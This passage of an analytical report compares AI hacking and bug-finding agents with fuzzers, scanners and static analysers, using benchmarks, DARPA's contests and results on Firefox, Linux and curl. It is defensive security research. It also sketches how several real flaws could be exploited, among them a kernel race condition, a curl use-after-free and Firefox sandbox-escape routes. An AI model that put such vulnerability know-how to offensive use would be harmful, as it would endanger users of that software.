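An agent's performance also depends on its scaffold. CyberEvolver starts with a plain agent. After a failed attempt, a model reads the log, diagnoses the failure and rewrites parts of the scaffold: the agent's strategy, its rules for using the terminal, the filter on what it sees, and its library of techniques. Several rewritten versions then compete. On the zero-day tasks, the plain agent with Kimi-K2.5 solved 20% in sixteen attempts, while CyberEvolver solved 37.5% with the same model and no more attempts. Giving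 the plain agent sixteen attempts instead of four added only 1.4 percentage points on average across all the benchmarks that Fan and colleagues used.

Closed models seem to be well ahead of these. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, reportedly scored 90% on version 1.0, which isn't directly comparable with version 2.1. If that figure is roughly right, agents can now exploit most of a set of critical web flaws, of which they could exploit only a few a year earlier. Fan and colleagues compared agents only with other agents, so their work doesn't show how ZAP would do on the same 40 applications. ZAP would probably miss some of the flaws, such as the lack of a permission check in a WordPress plugin for online courses, which lets strangers delete data.

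### Five flaws against nearly a hundred

ULTRARED, a security company, reported the opposite result in August 2025. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, Romy Haik of ULTRARED built an automated hacking system from several language models. One model tracked the whole operation, others chose what to try next and wrote the commands, and another read the output and checked whether the attack had succeeded. Haik ran the system against a few deliberately vulnerable machines. It found one flaw that allowed remote code execution, one SQL injection and three cross-site scripting flaws. ULTRARED's conventional scanner found nearly 100 vulnerabilities on the same machines.

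The agent reported many flaws that did not exist. A more serious problem was that it often carried out a successful attack and failed to notice. The count of five finds therefore depends as much on the model that judged the attacks as on the models that carried them out, and we can't tell from it how many attacks really worked. Haik concluded that language models are inventive attackers but poor at interpreting results. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem because people decided which of their agent's attacks had worked. Hackaday adds that a flaw that crashes the program is easier to recognise, even for a language model.

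ULTRARED sells the scanner that won, and Hackaday called the company's post something of an advertisement, though still a useful comparison. One reader objected in the comments that ULTRARED claimed its scanner had missed no flaws, which would require proving that the machines had no others. The choice of targets probably also helped the scanner, because practice machines tend to contain the well-known flaws that a scanner's catalogue lists. The flaw count also depends on whether the same mistake on ten pages counts once or ten times.

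The trial is weak evidence about how the best agents compare with the best scanners, even in 2025. The failure to recognise success is more informative, because ULTRARED's commercial interest doesn't explain it and an unattended attacker would need to recognise when an attack had worked.

### Bandit and the laptop

In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small team could check its code with a free model running on its own computer. They wrote a program called Snitch, connected it in turn to three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on a gaming laptop, and compared it with Bandit, a rule-based static analyser for Python. They ran both tools on three open-source projects totalling 101,816 lines of code.

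The trial measured Snitch's recall, meaning the share of Bandit's medium- and high-severity findings that Snitch also found, with half a point for a partial match. It also measured how often the findings that only Snitch reported were plainly wrong.

| Model | Recall, Beaverhabits | Wrong additional reports | Recall, Fail2ban | Wrong additional reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.25 | 88% | 0.00 | 80% |
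| Llama 3.1 | 0.25 | 46% | 0.03 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.01 | 14% |

The models' very low recall figures rest on very few findings. Bandit reported only four medium- or high-severity findings in Beaverhabits, a habit tracker, so a recall of 0.25 means one match. It reported 37 in Fail2ban, which blocks repeated failed logins, so 0.03 also means about one match. In the third project, the package manager Yum, Bandit reported nothing above low severity. Yohn and colleagues list a recall of zero for Yum, but recall is undefined when there are no findings to match.

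The bigger difficulty is that Bandit's findings were treated as the correct answers, so its recall was perfect by construction. Snitch lost marks for not repeating Bandit's false alarms and gained none for finding real flaws that Bandit had missed. Yohn and colleagues mention several possible finds of this kind, including an unsafe file path and an injection flaw in Beaverhabits, but say they could not verify them. The paper names precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, as one of its measures, but the results omit it. The text also gives a range of 49% to 90% for false positives, while the table shows 14% to 89%.

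Even so, Snitch was clearly a bad scanner. It often reported locations that did not exist. It flagged a standard constant representing Monday as a hard-coded secret, and it repeatedly flagged an ordinary way of storing settings as a leak. Snitch took between one and four hours per project, while Bandit took less than a minute.

Whether Snitch was an agent is doubtful. It sent each file to the model with the same fixed instructions and recorded the answer. It did not run commands or open a second file to see where a value came from. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, propose a measure that makes the distinction precise:

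$$\alpha = \frac{I(P;O)}{H(P)}$$

Here *P* is the sequence of actions a system takes, *O* is what it observes, *H*(*P*) is the uncertainty in the sequence, and *I*(*P*;*O*) is the part of that uncertainty that the observations explain. A system whose observations fully determine its next moves scores 1. A system that always takes the same steps has no uncertainty to explain, and Noumi and colleagues set its score at 0. Snitch went through the files regardless of what it found in them, so it would score about 0, like Bandit.

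Yohn and colleagues concede that closed models would probably do much better and that their design may have been too simple to support strong conclusions. The models they tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were also nearly two years old. The trial does support the narrow conclusion that in 2026, a small general-purpose model given one prompt is no substitute for a free analyser that runs in under a minute.

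### An agent against CodeQL and a fuzzer

Qwen 2.5, one of the same model families, won a similar contest after a lot more work. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version to find flaws in code. They had two larger models write out their reasoning about thousands of code samples, and kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Where the larger models kept failing, the researchers gave them written hints and tried again.

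They then built an agent around the trained model. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, helps map which functions in a project call which others. For each function that a fuzzing harness can reach, the agent shows the model the code along up to three call paths leading to it. The model can request the code of other functions before it classifies the target as vulnerable or not.

The targets were altered versions of five well-known projects, including the Nginx web server and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, with 25 known flaws among 8,826 functions. CodeQL found two of the flaws. The fuzzers, AFL++ for C and Jazzer for Java, ran for 24 hours on each harness and found relatively few. The agent found more than any conventional tool, whether it used VulnLLM-R, OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With VulnLLM-R, it took less than an hour per project. It also found 15 previously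 unknown flaws in current versions of five popular projects, a result that doesn't depend on how the researchers scored the comparison.

The contest favoured the agent in two ways. Each fuzzer had a single processor core, while VulnLLM-R ran on an H100, an expensive graphics processor, so running times don't translate directly into cost. The agent also got credit for a flaw if it marked any function that the official fix had changed, even for the wrong reason, while a fuzzer had to produce an input that triggered the flaw.

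The scoring rule matters because some of the models flagged so many functions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent marked 1,834 of FreeRDP's 3,347 functions as vulnerable, or 55%, though the project had two known flaws. Marking 55% of functions at random would find a flaw 55% of the time if the fix changed one function, and about 80% of the time if it changed two, since 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80. Checking all the warnings would take about 300 hours at ten minutes per function, and Nie and colleagues call the result unacceptable for practical use. o3 wrongly marked 1,057 functions in the same project. VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms of the three, and its overall recall was comparable to that of the other two, though it missed more flaws in Nginx. The two commercial models made correct judgements about Nginx code they had not been shown, so they may have learned how Nginx works, or even the flaws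 themselves, in training.

### How rare flaws turn good scores into false alarms

Nie and colleagues also tested VulnLLM-R on separate samples of code, where it scored an F1 of 0.72 in Python, 0.74 in C and 0.87 in Java. CodeQL and the other static analysers scored lower. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an analyser with 74% on both scores 0.74.

About half the samples in those tests were vulnerable, but vulnerable functions are much rarer in real projects. Suppose an analyser catches 74% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 26% of sound ones. When half the functions are vulnerable, 74% of its warnings are right. In the five projects, if each of the 25 flaws was confined to one function, the same analyser would catch about 18 of them and raise nearly 2,300 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be real.

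A second check on each warning has limited benefit. Noumi and colleagues work out the arithmetic for judging whether attacks on chatbots succeeded, and the same arithmetic applies here. If two checks make independent mistakes, the strengths of their evidence multiply, so a second check as good as the first would raise the share of warnings that are real from 0.8% to a little over 2%. If the second checker is the same model with the same weaknesses, it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and most of the gain disappears.

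A working attack is much stronger evidence of a flaw than another opinion that the flaw exists. For this reason, a fuzzer's crash is better evidence than a static warning, and CVE-Bench's grader checks for an altered database or a stolen file. This also gives attackers an advantage over defenders who use the same agent. If a script can try each reported flaw with little effort, an attacker can ignore a thousand false alarms as long as one attempt works, though failed attempts can alert the defenders. A defender who wants to fix the code has to read every report, unless the agent can demonstrate the flaw.

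### Why the winners differ

Differences in model strength explain much of the disagreement between trials. In 2024 GPT-4 succeeded where every weaker model scored zero with the same scaffold, and the Cybench agent improved twelvefold on CVE-Bench between early 2025 and 2026. The Bandit trial used small general-purpose models that were already old, so its result is weak evidence about frontier models.

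The scaffold can keep a good model from performing well. Noumi and colleagues describe a run on their own testing platform in which the final report confidently discussed files that the agent had never opened. The agent had worked in one long session, and its early evidence had dropped out of memory. They calculate that a memory of 200,000 tokens, with 12,000 taken up by fixed instructions, fills before the end of the seventh phase if each phase adds 28,000 tokens. If a separate agent does each phase and passes on a summary of 1,500 tokens, the memory has room for about 125 phases. These figures come from a simple model of memory, not from measurements. But Fang and colleagues suspected a similar cause when their agent took slightly fewer steps on average without the CVE descriptions (21.3) than with them (24.3), even though it had far more to find out without them.

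Rules work best on flaws that look alike wherever they occur. Many of Bandit's findings were like this, including weak hash functions, unsafe XML handling and programs started through a shell, and a rule finds them in every file at almost no cost. The flaws in Nginx and FreeRDP were memory errors, and CodeQL's standard rules found none of them. With memory errors, whether a line of code is safe can depend on what several other functions did first. An expert might have found some of the flaws by writing new rules for those projects, but the expert's time would have added to the cost.

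In three of the four trials, the winning system belonged to the people who ran the trial. Fang and colleagues built their agent, ULTRARED sells its scanner, and Nie and colleagues trained their model. This can happen without bad faith, because people spend months improving their own system and then run the other one with its default settings. In the fourth trial, Yohn and colleagues' own program lost, but they had put little effort into tuning it. A more convincing trial would give each tool to someone who is good at using it, on flaws that neither side chose, and would count the hours spent checking reports as part of the work.

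Such a trial would also need to test agents and conventional tools together, because attackers can combine them and two of the better agent results came from doing so. The best agents in the first CVE-Bench runs used sqlmap, and the agent that beat CodeQL used CodeQL itself to navigate the code.

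## Two DARPA competitions, nine years apart

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has twice held a contest for machines that find and fix software flaws without human help. In 2016 the teams had only conventional tools. In the second contest, which ended in August 2025, they also had language models and a budget to run them. Both times the organisers chose the targets and kept the score, unlike in several of the head-to-head trials, where teams graded their own systems.

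### Mayhem and DECREE

DARPA (2016) described its Cyber Grand Challenge as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. Each machine had to find flaws in compiled programs, attack its opponents' copies and repair its own. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the one-day final and then became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

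Mayhem ran a fuzzer and a symbolic-execution engine together and passed inputs between them. The fuzzer quickly covers the easy code, then gets stuck at a check such as 3*x* + 7 = 3,000,001. The symbolic-execution engine takes an input that reached the check, follows the program along the same path, records the conditions along the way and solves them for an input that passes. The fuzzer then alters that input to explore the code behind the check. Because the engine follows a known path, it doesn't have to consider every combination of branches.

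The programs ran on DECREE, a bare operating system that DARPA created for the contest. It had seven system calls, the requests that a program can make of the operating system, while Linux has hundreds. This made symbolic execution much easier, because the tools had little to model outside each program. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report on the system that won the second contest, calls the 2016 event a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture". Machines could therefore find, exploit and fix flaws on their own before language models could help, but only in programs written for the contest.

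### The rules in 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven finalists and the contest's records. Several of the researchers had competed in the contest and others had organised it, so they had good access but weren't outsiders.

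In the final, the systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks from 24 projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them for the competition, based on old flaws, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. In 16 tasks the flaws could be anywhere in a project. In the other 32, the system was given a recent code change and had to find what it had broken, so it knew roughly where to look.

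The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so every scored task had working harnesses. The organisers also included five tasks without harnesses but did not score them.

A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch. It could earn 1 more for correctly judging a static analyser's warning, and gain or lose up to 7 for linking findings about the same flaw. Slow submissions lost up to half their value. The organisers also multiplied each task's points by a factor for accuracy, which cost a system 6% if half its submissions were wrong and 13% if 60% were. These figures fit the formula

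$$1-(1-r)^4$$

where *r* is the share of correct submissions. The penalty is mild until most submissions are wrong, so teams could afford to take some risks.

Unlike the 2016 contest, this one did not involve writing exploits. An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but turning the crash into control of the computer is a separate and often harder job. The results are therefore evidence about finding and fixing flaws, and only indirectly about attacks.

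### What the seven systems found

In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA initially reported 70 planted flaws in the final, so early reports give lower percentages.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. One project's maintainers had meanwhile found and fixed one of the C flaws themselves. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 unplanted flaws, 12 of them patched. DARPA published its figure of 18 on the day it announced the winners, so later checking may explain the difference.

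No single system came close to 54. The figures below come from Kim and colleagues, except those in the last column, which are each team's total spending divided by the number of flaws it found.

| System | Team | Flaws found | Spent on models | Total spent | Final score | Cost per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 | $2,400 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 | $1,410 |
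| RoboDuck | Theori | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 | $940 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 | $2,690 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 | $2,060 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1 | $700 | $7,800 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The final scores are a poor guide to which methods work best because they depended so heavily on reliability. Buttercup and RoboDuck did well early on but then gained few points, probably because of a Wireshark task whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster found almost as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. According to Hackaday, Atlantis had a rule against altering the harnesses that would have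 blocked its work on every task, but the team fixed the mistake at the last moment.

### Inside Atlantis and Buttercup

When a task arrives, Atlantis compiles the project in several versions, finds the harnesses and gives the task a share of the remaining money. It then starts two groups of bug-finding programs, one built for the code's language and one that handles both languages.

For C code, the first group runs three fuzzers, libFuzzer, AFL++ and LibAFL, in parallel, because each works better on some programs than others. When one finds an input that reaches new code, the others can build on it. Random changes rarely produce a valid PDF or network message, so a language model reads the harness and writes a short script that generates inputs in the right format. Other agents in Atlantis look for suspicious code, trace how an input could reach it and try to write one that triggers the flaw.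 Their failed attempts also go to the fuzzers, because an input that almost triggers a flaw can be a good starting point.

Atlantis accepts a find only after rerunning the input in a copy of the organisers' environment and checking for a timeout, an out-of-memory error or a crash reported by a sanitizer. If the task concerns a code change, it also runs the input on the old version and discards it if that version crashes too. It then compares the function calls recorded at each crash to avoid counting the same flaw twice. Many Java flaws don't crash the program, so detectors in the fuzzing software check for forbidden behaviour instead. To demonstrate one type of flaw, an input has to make the program load a class whose name matches a set name exactly.

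Up to eight patching agents work on each confirmed flaw until one produces a patch that passes the checks. To check a patch, Atlantis applies it, rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's own tests.

Buttercup gives language models a smaller role. Its designers at Trail of Bits, a security company, broke the work into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. They also avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Fuzzers run in parallel and share their inputs. A model writes scripts that produce the first inputs, and later writes more scripts to reach functions the fuzzers have come close to but not entered. Another agent reads the code, using notes on common types of flaw, and repeatedly tries to write an input that causes a crash. For repairs, four agents work in turn to find the cause, choose a strategy, write the patch and, if the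 patch fails, work out what went wrong. Buttercup tests each patch against up to 15 different crashing inputs.

In both systems, the model only has to propose an input, and ordinary software decides whether it worked. ULTRARED's agent relied on a model for that decision, which was its weak point. The software can also be wrong. One flaw in systemd, a part of most Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once threw away a correct answer.

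### How much the fuzzers could have done alone

The contest results don't show how much fuzzers and models each contributed. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *OSS-CRS* that the organisers scored whole systems and had no way to trace a result to one technique. Kim and colleagues break down Atlantis's 118 verified inputs by module, and 84 of them (71%) came from the module for both languages. But that module uses fuzzers and language models together, so the breakdown doesn't separate their contributions. Some of the logs were also incomplete.

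Team Atlanta was the only finalist to build a hybrid of fuzzing and symbolic execution, the combination at the centre of Mayhem's winning design in 2016. The hybrid contributed 1.7% of Atlantis's results, according to Chin and colleagues, which amounts to two inputs if that is a share of the 118. The technique was close to optional in 2025, though it may be more useful than the figure suggests, because a fuzzer or a model may have reached the same flaws first.

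Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran an experiment that is the best substitute for a breakdown. They tested ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the planted flaws, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness. In three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs tend to need a more complicated structure, and the starting inputs supplied with the Java projects were worse.

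Of the 54 flaws that the finalists found, these fuzzers missed 22, so plain fuzzing could have found the other 32. The researchers ran the fuzzers only on harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw, which favored the fuzzers. But the fuzzers might have found more with a longer run or better starting inputs.

Language models probably account for most of the 22. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted mainly of ordinary fuzzers and language models, and each found several flaws that the fuzzers alone had missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks about a code change, where a model can read the change and reason about what it broke. Two teams also had a conventional tool for these tasks, a directed fuzzer that steers towards chosen lines of code, but it found no flaw in them that the other teams missed. Other flaws could be reached only with input that was compressed, URL-encoded or in a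 strict file format, which a model can produce once it has read the code. The models failed at longer chains of exact steps, such as encrypting data with AES and then encoding the result.

BugBuster's results are a reason not to give the models too much credit. Its team relied on fuzzing and program analysis, used models mainly to suggest starting inputs, and spent about $1,100 on them. BugBuster still found 41 flaws, only two fewer than Atlantis, whose team spent 27 times as much on models. By contrast, Tyler Nighswander, who led Theori's team, said that its system, RoboDuck, would still function without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. But RoboDuck ran fuzzers in the contest, and nobody scored it without them.

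These results make it harder to say that agents outclass conventional tools, because the two best systems of 2025, which outperformed plain fuzzing, contained fuzzers themselves and used sanitizers to confirm many of their finds. The language models mostly took over work that people used to do, such as writing sample inputs and reading code to decide where to look, rather than replacing the conventional tools. Stronger models may need less supporting software. Zhang, Park and colleagues expect simpler designs to become possible, though they think models will still need other tools to catch their mistakes.

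### What $152 bought

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a success as any accepted input, patch, judgement on a warning or linked set of findings, so one flaw could produce four successes. The seven teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on models. That total would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but the records list only 590 submissions after duplicates are removed, including wrong ones. The average therefore probably counts duplicates, such as the more than 1,200 inputs Lacrosse produced for a single flaw.

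The cost per flaw found, a more useful measure, was between about $940 and $2,700 for every system except Lacrosse, including the cost of patching. That is still cheap compared with most expert labour, but it excludes development costs. Each finalist received $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in model credits to build its system, and the teams' work over two years cost far more.

Plain fuzzing was cheaper for the flaws it could find. The three runs used 8,906 processor hours and found 34 flaws. At an assumed five cents an hour, that is about $450, or $13 per flaw. A real search would cost more, because nobody would know in advance which of the 301 harnesses to run, but the models' advantage in 2025 was still the range of flaws they could find rather than their price.

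### Later runs on the same flaws

In February 2026, members of the winning team gave all 63 crashes to ten combinations of coding agent and model, and asked for patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combinations fixed about 45 correctly and the weakest about 36. An earlier version of one of these agents, Claude Code with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had fixed 33 in the same test. All the finalists together had fixed 43, but they had to find the flaws first, while the 2026 agents started with an input that caused the crash. The agents had no special instructions or custom software for the job.

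About a fifth of the patches from the best agents passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Some agents made a buffer larger instead of correcting the calculation that overflowed it. The researchers found these mistakes by reading all 630 patches by hand. When another agent chose among the patches from three different agents, it usually did at least as well as the best of the three agents. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

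For finding flaws, the closest thing to a rerun is a test of Atlantis on new targets. Chin and colleagues found that more than six months after the final, all seven systems were free to download but largely unusable outside their original teams. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 terabytes of storage. These obstacles would have slowed criminals as well as defenders, at least for a while. Chin and colleagues then adapted Atlantis's bug-finding programs to run on a single computer, leaving out symbolic execution because it caused problems with many projects.

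They ran this version on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, with 16 processor cores and at most $50 for language models per project. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, at an average model cost of no more than $40 per bug. Some of the projects had already been fuzzed for years. The researchers don't report a comparable run with a fuzzer alone. By the time of publication, maintainers had confirmed or fixed four of the bugs and had not yet replied about the other six.

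## Heavily tested software: Firefox, the Linux kernel and curl

Ordinary fuzzers could find more than half of the flaws that DARPA's organisers planted in 2025. Firefox, the Linux kernel and the file-transfer tool curl are a harder test, because their developers had already run fuzzers and static analysers on them for years and fixed the flaws that turned up. A flaw that an agent finds there is usually one that those tools missed, so these projects provide the clearest evidence of what agents can find that conventional tools can't.

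The evidence is still somewhat biased in favour of agents, because fuzzers had already found most of the bugs they were going to find in these programs. A reverse test would have agents find and fix a program's bugs first, then count how many more a fuzzer finds.

### A race that gave no signal

Google's fuzzer syzkaller has tested the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, continuously since 2016. Bajaj and colleagues still found about 200 distinct crashes in it with the help of language models, and more than 20 of the bugs now have CVE numbers. The bug they explain most fully, CVE-2026-31419, was in the code that lets several network connections work as one. Their exploit for it won a $10,000 reward from Google.

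In one mode, this code sends every packet over all the connections. It sends a copy over each connection except the last, which gets the original, and the kernel then releases the original's memory. To tell whether a connection was the last, the code checked a list that another thread running at the same time could change.

Suppose the list contains connections A and B. The code copies the packet for A, finds that B is last and sends the original over B. At that moment, another thread adds connection C. The code moves on to C, finds that C is now last and uses the original packet again, even though that packet's memory may now hold something else. An attacker who controls what that memory holds may be able to take over the kernel. The fix changed one line so that the code compares its position in the list with a count made before it starts.

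The flaw survived from January 2022 to March 2026. A coverage-guided fuzzer stops exploring paths that no longer lead to new code. Sending a packet and adding a connection are routine, so each had probably stopped yielding new coverage long before. The flaw appears only when the two overlap within a very short time. That timing adds no coverage, so coverage can't guide the fuzzer toward the race before it goes wrong.

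Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a share *s* of the fuzzer's test runs exercises both paths together, and the timing is right in a share *p* of those runs, the average number of runs before a crash is

$$N = \frac{1}{s\,p}$$

If *s* is one in 100,000 and *p* is one in 10,000, the fuzzer needs a billion runs. If half of all runs exercise both paths, it needs only 20,000, even though the timing is no easier to hit. These numbers are illustrative, but the agent helped in this way. It read the code, linked the functions that send packets with those that change the configuration, and used a syzkaller setting to focus the fuzzer on them.

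The cause was not obvious from the crash report. The agent guessed that it was a race condition and, after many failed attempts, wrote a program that proved it. This took several hours and no human effort. An expert could have pointed syzkaller at the same code, but Bajaj and colleagues note that few people review code for this kind of flaw and that the kernel has tens of millions of lines. The agent and the fuzzer found the flaw together, so the case is better evidence of what they can do in combination than of what the agent can do alone.

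### Flaws that show up on reading

Fuzzers miss some flaws that are easy to see. In XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, the code was supposed to reuse a buffer if it was large enough, according to a comment, but the test on the next line was reversed. To trigger the bug, a fuzzer would have needed a harness that called an obscure function with buffers of several sizes while controlling the data arriving over the network. The flaw shipped in macOS from September 2023 to March 2026. Another XNU flaw, more than ten years old, was deep in a network protocol. To reach it, Bajaj and colleagues' agent wrote its own version of the other side of the connection.

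In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes finding a remotely reachable flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server by querying OpenAI's o3 without tools or a scaffold. But Heelan was already auditing that server, so an expert had chosen which code the model examined.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has used both AI-powered and traditional code analysers for longer than most people. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the AI-powered ones are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. They can detect code that contradicts its comment or departs from a protocol's specification, draw on information about how other libraries behave, and check code for platforms on which the project cannot run an analyser. He added that they had found new instances of familiar errors but had not yet reported a new kind of flaw.

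Many of curl's recent vulnerabilities were probably of kinds that fuzzers don't usually find. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 that year. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them. Most of the other 67 presumably did not corrupt memory, so a fuzzer with a sanitizer would have had no crash to detect.

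Firefox has a similar gap. It runs each website's content in a sandbox, a process with few rights, so an attacker who takes over that process still has to break out of it. Such escapes are very hard to find by fuzzing, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In one case, a sandboxed process could send any image to the browser's main process, which would decode it. This is a flaw because the main process shouldn't decode data from an untrusted source. But nothing crashes, so recognising the flaw requires knowledge of which processes to trust. Fuzzers also missed simpler flaws. A table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit number in Firefox's layout code, but the fuzzers had run for years without trying a table of the right form.

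### From about 25 fixes a month to 423

Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The monthly total rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

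Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, roughly a third of them with Mythos Preview again, a third with other models, and a third with fuzzing and other methods. Language models therefore account for about 345 of the 423, or 82%, not counting any bugs that outsiders found with them. Fuzzing and the other methods account for about 37, which is more than Mozilla's total for a normal month in 2025. The older methods were clearly still finding bugs, but language models found about nine times as many in the same month.

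CVE counts don't show most of this increase, and by that measure Firefox 150 looked like an ordinary release. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, so three CVE numbers cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, and one of those three covers 154.

Mozilla built the system that found these bugs on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Many copies of the agent run at once on separate virtual machines, and each gets one file and an instruction that amounts to "there is a bug here, find it and build a test case". The agent then runs its test case against Firefox. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and pass the results to engineers. Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earlier, but those models only read the code and raised too many false alarms. Mozilla attributes the improvement to the agent's ability to run tests, along with better models.

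In February, Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files and found 22 confirmed security bugs, 14 of them high severity, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*. Mythos Preview found twelve times as many two months later, but Mozilla had developed and tuned its own system in between, and had already found "an impressive amount" by running Opus 4.6 on it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the increase came from the change of model and how much from Mozilla's system.

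Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug, not that anyone has a working attack. Mozilla assigns the rating from the type of crash and generally doesn't build exploits, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. When it tests for sandbox escapes, Mozilla assumes that the attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process by some other means. A real attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has done this, writing a browser exploit that used four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

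Some defences held. Outside researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox by tampering with shared templates, called prototypes, in the main process. Mozilla froze these templates by default instead of fixing each case separately. According to the logs, the models tried this route many times and failed.

The search also missed many flaws. Several generations of models had already searched Firefox's code by November 2026, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of its GPT-6 Astra model for approved customers. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 more high-severity flaws in the browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*.

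### One flaw in curl

Mythos Preview did much worse on curl. In May 2026, someone with access to the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for Stenberg's team and sent them a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent some hours on them, accepted one and rated it low severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he acknowledged that he could judge by only one project.

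Part of the explanation is that other AI tools had searched curl for bugs before Mythos Preview did. Over the previous eight to ten months, products from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs. The method was also weaker than Mozilla's. The model read files and checked each suspected bug by rereading the source, whereas Mozilla's agents had to produce a working test case.

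The reason was not a shortage of flaws, since curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release by late May, already a record, and 81 for the year by November. AISLE alone has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year. Stenberg writes that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months.

Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most serious flaw on 15 September. It is a mistake in how curl handles HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, and she found it with OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic runs for open-source projects. If curl uploads a file to a malicious server, the server can make curl use memory it has already released, and possibly run the attacker's code. The curl team rated the flaw high severity. As of May, the most recent curl flaw with that rating dated from October 2023. The May scan covered the HTTP/2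 code and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so if this flaw was already there, the scan missed it.

Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, and the server has to get the layout of curl's memory right. That layout differs between systems, so a crash is the most likely outcome.

OSS Scanner sent a further 45 reports on 5 November, all labelled as vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five of them (11%) as vulnerabilities, all at low severity. The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the share accepted. The maintainers classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong, because its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing. The agents are good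 at spotting errors but bad at judging whether an error matters to security, which Stenberg says is also true of human reporters.

### What $1.2 million found in the kernel

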